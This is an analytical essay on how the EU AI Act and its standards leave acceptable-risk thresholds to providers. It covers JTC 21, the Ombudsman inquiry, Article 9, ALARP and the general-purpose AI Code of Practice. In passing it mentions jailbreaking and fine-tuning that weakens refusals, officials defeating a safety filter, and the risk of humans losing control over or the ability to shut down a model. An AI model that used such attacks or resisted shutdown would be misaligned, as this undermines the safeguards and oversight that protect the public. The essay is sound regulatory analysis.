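The EU pays some of the cost. It gives operating grants averaging about €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These grants cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, has received €1.65 million in grants for specific projects. In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) also said that fundamental rights experts were taking part far more than in other product safety work. It named Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's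 rights online.

Some of these organisations have active roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk and quality management, ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work. So industry is not the only interest represented on the committee, even if Gornet is right that large multinationals are over-represented in European standards bodies and have significant influence there.

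National members don't approve every draft. The draft on quality management failed its enquiry vote because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the draft went to a formal vote after revision, and that the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for public enquiry until the end of July 2026.

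This work takes time, and the Commission has pressed the committee to go faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the most important AI standards. The faster pace is probably hardest on members who were already short of time.

The Commission also influences the text. Seven of its officials were registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman. Observers may advise but not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found, among other problems, that the technical requirements were not at the right level of detail.

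The checklist they used shows why this is difficult to fix. Under it, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. It should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can perhaps do all of this for a functional property such as resistance to a known attack. But if it sets a maximum gap for fairness, it is arguably interpreting discrimination law, and if it sets no maximum, it leaves the provider a choice that could well be arbitrary.

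ETUC's newsletter describes the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, as dealing with bias that a system's provider or deployer did not intend. If the developer of the hiring tool deliberately favoured applicants without career breaks, putting many mothers at a disadvantage, the resulting disparity might therefore fall outside the standard. Discrimination law would still apply, but the standard might not prompt an engineer following it to look for the disparity.

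### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervised them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

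The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones to ensure the appropriate level of safety and protection of fundamental rights. Who does the work matters much more because it involves these discretionary choices.

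In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing them should be open too. The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that releasing drafts and minutes before then would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

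The Commission may be right about current law. In an April 2026 follow-up letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The result is still awkward in practice, because the public has a right to read the rule only after the committee has chosen it. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but they must do so without knowing who wanted a particular sentence or what the alternatives were.

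The Commission objected to the expert group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude every company that develops AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy the ban on conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a committee can publish them without excluding anyone. The Commission said only one thing about publication, which was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

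The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to meaningful review, and was trying to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

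Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is useful but mild, because she cannot compel the Commission and has asked it only to encourage private organisations to be more open. The finding of no maladministration concerns the Commission's supervision, and doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards will protect anyone's rights.

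### Should a committee set the level at all?

Greater openness would show who made the choices about rights, but some critics think a standards committee shouldn't be making them. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains how the EU meant to divide the work. Lawmakers decide what a product must achieve, and standards bodies find the technical means. For example, an EU law limits boat noise to a certain number of decibels. Engineers can then work out how to build and test a boat that meets the limit, without deciding how much noise people by a lake should put up with.

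The AI Act offers no such number for most of its requirements. It calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so whoever applies it has to decide how many errors are too many. When the system identifies faces for the police, that is partly a decision about how many innocent people may be stopped by mistake. If a standard sets the limit, national standards bodies vote on it. Galvagna argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights supports the objection, since it requires any limitation on a right to be proportionate and provided for by law.

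The reply is that without a standard, individual companies generally set the level themselves, as Galvagna also points out. A committee that includes trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies has a better claim to speak for the public than one provider's product team. Its drafts also go through a public enquiry and a review by the Commission, while a company's internal threshold may go through neither. On this view, a committee that declines to set a level out of respect for democracy leaves the decision to companies, which have the strongest interest in a lenient one.

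A standard that sets no limit does have one advantage over a standard that sets a bad one. If a harmonised standard permitted a ten-point gap in hiring, every provider with a smaller gap could invoke the presumption of compliance, and a regulator would have more trouble challenging them. If the standard sets no limit, a regulator can still argue that a provider's own limit was too lax, but only if it can find out what that limit was and has the resources to argue about it. Otherwise common industry practice may become the measure of compliance, as Edelman found in American employment law.

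More seats for civil society would improve the committee's work but wouldn't settle who has the authority to choose. Galvagna supports more funding for civil society groups but doubts that they can supply the missing political and legal guidance. She therefore also proposes that the European Commission write its own requirements, known as common specifications, as the Act allows, or that a public benchmarking institute take up the questions the committee avoids. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

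Public authorities have set numerical thresholds for contested harms before. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employers' selection procedures. If one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring tool that recommends 30% of men and 20% of women would fall below this threshold, because 20 is two-thirds of 30.

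The four-fifths rule is crude. It is unreliable when there are few applicants, and an employer may treat 81% as proof that it hasn't discriminated. The rule also didn't settle the argument about what fairness means. But the agencies published it under their own names, so employers and critics knew what the threshold was and who had set it. EU law has no equivalent figure for AI hiring tools. The AI Act leaves the details largely to JTC 21, and the provider chooses the threshold wherever JTC 21 doesn't set one.

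## What does EU law require of providers of high-risk AI systems?

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes recruitment, grading exams, scoring credit applicants and assessing asylum claims. AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, forms a separate high-risk group. Because recruitment is on the list, the provider of the hiring tool has to follow a legal procedure when it sets a threshold for unfairness, though it may have to choose the threshold itself.

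### The steps of Article 9

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. After launch, it must also evaluate risks revealed by data on the system's use. It must then adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures to address the risks it has identified.

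The provider of the hiring tool would have to act if it found that the model had learned from past hiring records to mark mothers down for career breaks. It would also have to deal with foreseeable misuse, such as busy recruiters reading only the ten highest-ranked applications despite instructions to look at the rest. If customers' data showed a year after launch that applicants over 55 rarely reached an interview, the provider would have to deal with that too.

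Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate, and give customers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. So if retraining the model would work, the provider can't just put a warning about career breaks in the manual instead.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose most large employers in a city buy the same hiring tool, so an applicant it ranks low has little chance at any of them. The provider could argue that this harm comes from its customers' choices and that no change to the software would remove it. Article 9 also does little to address Kaminski's question of whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose at all.

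Before launch, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. A provider that has set a limit of five percentage points on the gap between men and women therefore can't quietly raise it to eight after measuring seven. But it could have chosen eight, or a different measure of fairness, at the start.

### Judged acceptable by whom?

After all these steps, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". This wording doesn't specify who makes that judgment. The Act's preamble comes closest, in a passage reproduced in *Recital 65*, a page hosted by the German data protection firm DATUREX. The passage makes the provider responsible for identifying and mitigating the risks, and calls for significant decisions to be justified and documented. In practice, the provider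 decides first whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree.

The wording also leaves open what kind of judgement counts. The more plausible reading is that an authority or court could reject a judgement that a careful provider would not have made, because Article 9 would rule out very little if the provider only had to sincerely find the risk acceptable. No court has ruled on this yet.

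The separate judgement about overall risk matters because small risks can accumulate. The provider might accept a slight disadvantage for women, another for older applicants and a third for people with foreign diplomas, but a 57-year-old woman with a foreign diploma could face all three.

### Who checks before the sale?

For most uses listed in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to check the provider's work before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for every listed use except biometrics, which covers systems that recognise or categorise people by features such as their faces.

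*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires only three checks, all of which the provider makes itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 9. It also verifies that the way it designed the system and plans to monitor it matches the documentation. It can then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

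The alternative is assessment by a notified body, the kind of outside assessor that reviews medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the management system. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

| Type of system | Check before sale | Article 9 applies from |
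|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

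A company selling face recognition must have a notified body assess its system if it has no harmonised standard or common specification to follow, presumably because there is then less to check its self-assessment against. A company selling a hiring tool assesses itself whether or not a standard exists, which is odd because a missing standard leaves it more room for its own judgement too.

The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. A shortage of notified bodies could delay the change even if internal control performed badly.

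A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. The provider of a self-updating hiring tool therefore partly decides how far the tool may change before anyone has to assess it again.

### The postponement

These requirements do not bind providers yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Six days before the first date, an amendment to the Act entered into force: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". It postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the official text hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

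*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that the amendments were made because technical standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Enforcing a duty to reach an "acceptable" level of risk would have been awkward before anyone had explained how to meet it. Because enforcement was delayed, no provider has had to defend its residual risks to an authority under Article 9, so there is no enforcement record to judge the requirements by.

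Some systems may never have to comply. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, Article 9 will apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. But a private employer could go on using an old tool that never went through the process Article 9 requires, long after newer competing tools had.

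The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 9 does not apply directly, so the safety of AI in an industrial robot will depend mainly on machinery law. If the law governing a regulated product allows self-assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to choose outside assessment merely because the product contains a high-risk AI component.

The same regulation defines adequacy more precisely for one specific harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

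Deciding what counts as "sufficiently" still takes judgement, but the provider has to demonstrate an effect on a specific failure that testers can try to provoke. Article 9 contains no comparable definition, and it covers risks as different as a missed heart attack and an unfair rejection.

### What the draft standard adds

Providers who want more detail can use harmonised standards, which are voluntary but carry a presumption of compliance. If a provider has followed one, an authority that disagrees has to show why the system does not comply. A provider that has not followed a standard must demonstrate compliance itself.

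The draft on quality management that failed its first vote is now the only standard of this kind for high-risk systems. It covers the company's procedures and responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard to support the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

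The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, addresses residual risk. ETUC reported that the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. It went out for public enquiry in May 2026. Article 9 does not say who judges whether residual risks are acceptable, but the draft's introduction, previewed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, makes the provider responsible for this. The scope requires providers to set objective criteria for the evaluation, but adds that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

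The table of contents shows the order of work:

- Under clause 4.2.2, management sets a policy for establishing the criteria.
- Clause 4.4 covers the criteria themselves, with one process for setting and updating those for residual risk and another for overall residual risk.
- Clause 9 deals with risk control. The provider works through a hierarchy of measures, implements them, verifies them, evaluates what risk remains and checks that it has missed nothing.
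- Clause 10 covers the evaluation of the overall residual risk.

The free preview of the draft ends partway through the definitions, so the public can see only the headings of these clauses. The requirements themselves are behind a paywall, including any on what makes a criterion objective, whom the provider must consult, and whether cost may count. The public definitions describe consultation as useful for considering different views when setting the criteria, but a remark in a definition doesn't oblige anyone to consult. Two annexes, also paywalled, cover evidence for the criteria and how to set them for interference with fundamental rights.

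A criterion can be objective and still lax. Two engineers with the same data would agree on whether the hiring tool keeps the gap between men and women within ten percentage points, and they could agree just as well if the limit were thirty.

The headings closely resemble those of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, but clause 9 has no heading for weighing benefits against a residual risk that fails the criteria. The drafters may have put this weighing elsewhere. If they left it out, a provider whose system failed the criteria would have to reduce the risk further or keep the system off the market. Anticipating this, providers might set looser criteria at the start.

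The draft is still some way from having legal effect. Finland's national standards body set a deadline of 9 July 2026 for comments (SFS, 2026). Its German counterpart, DIN, held a later round on a German and English edition, which it sells from €173.40, and closed that round on 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). No result of the European vote had been made public by early December, though iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date.

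Under the emergency measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in 2025, a draft that receives a favourable vote at the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with critics' comments in the next version. An equality body that asked for a maximum gap in hiring might therefore have to wait for the second edition while providers were already using the first.

If the Commission cited the draft without restrictions, a provider could gain a legal presumption of compliance with Article 9 by following the right process to set its own limit, even if nobody outside the company had approved it. The Commission could prevent this by restricting or refusing the citation, and it has some reason to, since under its own checklist standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 9, which could include examples of unacceptable residual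 risks.

### As low as possible, or as low as reasonable?

A provider also has to know when to stop reducing a risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable. A provider can nearly always add one more safeguard, so it cannot determine when it has done enough under a duty that disregards cost.

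Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risk. The standard's European version then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce risks as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account. The notified bodies' industry group complained that this made it unclear when a product was ready for sale. Some consultants advised manufacturers to record their cost calculations in a separate document.

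The rule thus encouraged companies to hide the reasoning an assessor would most want to see. Assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that this is close to circular. "State of the art" seems to mean current good industry practice, and standards both reflect that practice and help to define it.

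They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which residual risks would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". A provider could then weigh costs and benefits openly and defend the result. They didn't want to leave this weighing entirely to companies, so they also called for regulators to give guidance and for the people affected to have a say.

The best-known version of such a test is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It comes from British safety law, in particular a 1949 judgment about a miner killed when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The employer must reduce a risk unless the employer can show that the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

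Suppose a system that prioritises emergency calls sometimes misses heart attacks. One extra safeguard would prevent harm valued at €1 million a year and cost €2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate when lives are at stake. If the safeguard cost €100 million, the provider could leave it out under ALARP, but not under a duty to reduce risk as far as possible regardless of cost.

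ALARP normally operates between two limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Companies do the weighing between these limits, which they don't choose themselves.

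The final text of Article 9 partly follows each side. Legislators replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", but dropped the word "reasonably" from the judgement of acceptability. They left out Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits, and moved Parliament's wording about involving experts and outside stakeholders to the preamble, which isn't binding. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and calls for an "appropriate balance" in applying the Act's requirements.

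Teichmann's 2025 article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this text using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. On this reading, the Act's banned practices pose intolerable risks, while high-risk systems pose risks that are tolerable only once the provider has reduced them until the burden of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A system whose risk remains unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures should stay off the market. Providers should also be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it.

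This is a sensible way to run a company's risk process, but a less convincing reading of the law. "Technically feasible" refers to what engineers can do, which includes building the €100 million safeguard. The Commission's history with medical devices also suggests that it may resist a test based on cost. The EU's general principle of proportionality will probably allow some consideration of cost, but it's unclear whether that would amount to ALARP.

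The comparison with British limits is also loose, because the Act bans certain uses of AI, whereas the British figures rule out certain levels of risk. For a legal use such as hiring, the Act sets no number above which the risk becomes intolerable. Teichmann draws on other law to partly fill this gap, arguing that remaining bias that produces systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination.

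Critics may find the duty to reduce risk more useful than the duty to bring it to an acceptable level. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool accepts a ten-point gap, and an outside expert shows that a week of retraining would halve it. The provider can defend the ten-point limit as a value judgement, but it will have more trouble explaining why it did not make a feasible fix.

### Can enforcement make up for self-assessment?

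In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung (2025) argue that many of the Act's central provisions delegate critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. A provider identifies the risks, decides which of them are acceptable and, for most Annex III uses, certifies the result. In some cases it also decides whether its system counts as high-risk, because the Act exempts certain Annex III systems that the provider assesses as posing no significant risk. This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile job applicants.

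National market surveillance authorities can overrule a provider's judgement that its mitigations are adequate. They can demand the provider's training data and its technical documentation, which must describe the risk management system. Under stricter conditions, they can also get the source code. They can order the provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. They can act even against a system that complies with the Act if they find it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that sets a lax limit and meets it could therefore still face intervention.

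Some cases go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. Under the 2026 amendments, shown in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, it alone supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI company built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office could enter the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and order access to the system. It could also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refused to comply. A small firm selling a similar tool built on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority.

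For breaches of Article 9, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms. A hiring software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, which is a serious sum for a company that size but perhaps less than it would earn by keeping its tool on sale.

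These powers address part of the objection. They also meet a condition that Coglianese and Lazer considered important, because an authority can penalise a provider for failing to look for a risk as well as for failing to reduce it. For example, a provider that never tested its tool for bias couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know the tool was biased.

But the market surveillance authority usually acts after the system is in use, and it has to learn of the problem first. Anyone can complain to it, but a woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects is unlikely to know she has grounds to complain. Equality bodies can get the documentation where their work requires it, though since the amendments they have to ask the authority for it. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the provider of a hiring tool often has to discover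 that its tool discriminates before it can report it.

Smuha and Yeung's point about redress is harder to answer. The Act gives people a right to complain and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. It doesn't entitle them to compensation from the provider, so they would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The protection that the authorities add will depend on whether they have the staff to question a provider's limits before anyone complains. Several countries were late even in setting up their authorities.

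## Who decides for the most capable general-purpose models?

The company selling the hiring tool may have built it on a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The developer of that model has separate duties under the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are specific to such high capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

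Article 55 does not specify the level at which a systemic risk becomes acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a procedure for setting one. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission says signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, and enforcement then focuses on whether they follow it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a presumption of conformity, but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

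### Tiers and a safety margin

Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, each signatory writes a safety framework with its acceptance criteria and its reasons for choosing them. Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider also outlines the safeguards each tier calls for and explains why following this scheme keeps the risk acceptable.

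Suppose a provider tests how often its model can break into a simulated company network without human help. It requires its strongest safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 50% of attempts, and the new model succeeds in 42%. The provider must add a safety margin to this result, because the model might become more capable after the test, the testers might not have brought out its full ability, or attackers might get round the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the provider chooses its size. A margin of five percentage points would leave the model below the threshold, while a margin of ten would mean it needs the strongest safeguards.

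Under Measure 4.2, the provider may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. NIST also advises developers to stop when a risk is unacceptable, but signatories of the Code commit to doing so and must explain their decision to a regulator.

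Providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, and defining the criteria in advance only partly keeps them from adjusting it just before a release. CSET concedes the first point but argues that advance criteria do prevent such adjustments. A provider has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and by then it may well know the test results. It can also update the framework later. If the next model succeeded in 55% of attempts, the provider could raise the tier to 60%. It would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the change would be hard to hide from the regulator.

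The rule about an unreached tier has a similar weakness. It doesn't cap the risk, since a provider whose model reaches the top tier can define a higher tier. It does make the provider consider a more dangerous model than the one it has, and estimate when it will build one.

### What makes a safeguard appropriate?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. Its two examples of such attacks are jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse) and fine-tuning (training the model a little further to weaken its refusals).

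How robust a safeguard is depends partly on how the provider releases the model. A filter that scans a chatbot's answers can work well on the provider's servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. The measure's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and initially giving access only to vetted users.

The Code is fairly demanding about whether safeguards work. Providers must test their safeguards under attack, and more thoroughly the more their decision to accept the risk relies on those safeguards. They must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a model whose testers have brought out its full abilities. Moonshot published a similar comparison, but signatories must report theirs to the AI Office, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant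 test.

Adequacy is harder to determine. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The purpose of safeguards is to keep risks acceptable, and the provider defines what is acceptable. A filter that stops nine out of ten attacks could therefore be appropriate at one company but not at another.

The Code does refer to an outside standard, the state of the art, which providers will often have to match. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. Without the higher standard, those few competitors could have set the norm for themselves, much as medical device makers did. Under this definition, a provider can't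 defend a weak safeguard merely by pointing out that its rivals use the same one. But someone outside the company has to know the research well enough to say what a better safeguard would have been.

### Who decides, and who sees the reasons?

The provider decides whether to release the model. The Code suggests making senior managers in charge of research or products responsible for the risk. This gives the model a named risk owner, but one with an interest in releasing it. A different executive, who doesn't run those businesses, should monitor the risk, and a board committee should oversee both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers providers a checklist for dividing these roles.

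Governments and other outsiders have no vote in the provider's decisions. The provider must describe in its framework whether their input influences those decisions and, if so, how, but it seems to be allowed to say that it doesn't. The requirement to involve independent evaluators is stronger, because the provider must normally let them test the model. It can skip this step if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Even when evaluators do take part, the provider decides what to do with their evidence.

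The provider then sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires this report to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company took the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

The second item is the most unusual. If a provider states that its reasoning depends on attackers being unable to disable a certain filter, and someone publishes a way to disable it, the provider has to update the report. Even an official who knows little about the model can then ask whether the condition has failed. The Nimrod safety case would have been easier to challenge if it had stated what would prove it wrong.

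But the AI Office doesn't approve the report. The provider may submit it as late as the day of release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with the reasons. A model can therefore have millions of users before any official has read its developer's reasons for considering it safe enough.

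Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny.

### Which harms need measurable tiers?

Providers can't leave out four risks, which Appendix 1.4 lists:

1. Helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
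2. Humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
3. Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. Harmful manipulation, or strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must use measurable tiers for these four risks. They must also look for other systemic risks, and Appendix 1.1 lists many candidates, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health and democratic processes. If a provider finds that tiers don't suit one of these other risks, it may instead define "other appropriate" criteria, which don't have to be measurable.

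Discrimination may not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can score women lower for career breaks, so a provider could argue that its new model adds no systemic risk, however many employers use it. But the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a basis for disagreeing. If the provider's argument succeeded, dealing with the bias would be left mainly to the company selling the hiring tool, which may know little about how the underlying model learned it.

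There is a reasonable case for treating the harms differently. If the Code required every provider to express unfairness as a number, some would pick whichever number was easiest to meet. A written account of who might suffer and why the company thinks the remaining harm tolerable could be more honest. However, the AI Office can hardly check whether a company has met a criterion such as "no undue effect on equality", whereas it can check whether a model scored above 50% on a hacking test.

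Compulsory tiers don't remove the disagreement either. In the case of manipulation, testers can count how many people change their minds after talking to a model. But to turn that count into a tier, they must decide which of those people the model misled and which it persuaded with good arguments.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Code asks providers for reasons, and the AI Act gives the Commission the power to challenge them. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. They build on one another:

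- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require mitigations if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

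When the EU's powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, officials have considerable power to evaluate models under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August. They can ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and any level of access the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they were testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts the experts had with the provider or other developers during at least the previous year. The AI Office could therefore run its own tests on a model and wouldn't have to rely on the provider to explain it, the way the FAA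 relied on Boeing to explain MCAS.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. In ordinary proceedings, the provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine.

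The Commission would find it harder to show that a provider's acceptance criterion is too lax. Article 55 contains no limit to compare it with, and disagreeing about where a tier belongs probably doesn't amount to a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider's reasoning were poor. If a provider claimed that its filter made a dangerous model acceptable and officials got round the filter in an afternoon, they could challenge the claim without settling how much risk society should accept.

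The AI Office also needs people who can do this. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone, and for higher pay to compete with AI companies for specialists. The AI Office can draw on a European Commission panel of 60 independent scientists, who can alert it to systemic risks, but most of them have other jobs.

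### First requests, and no finding yet

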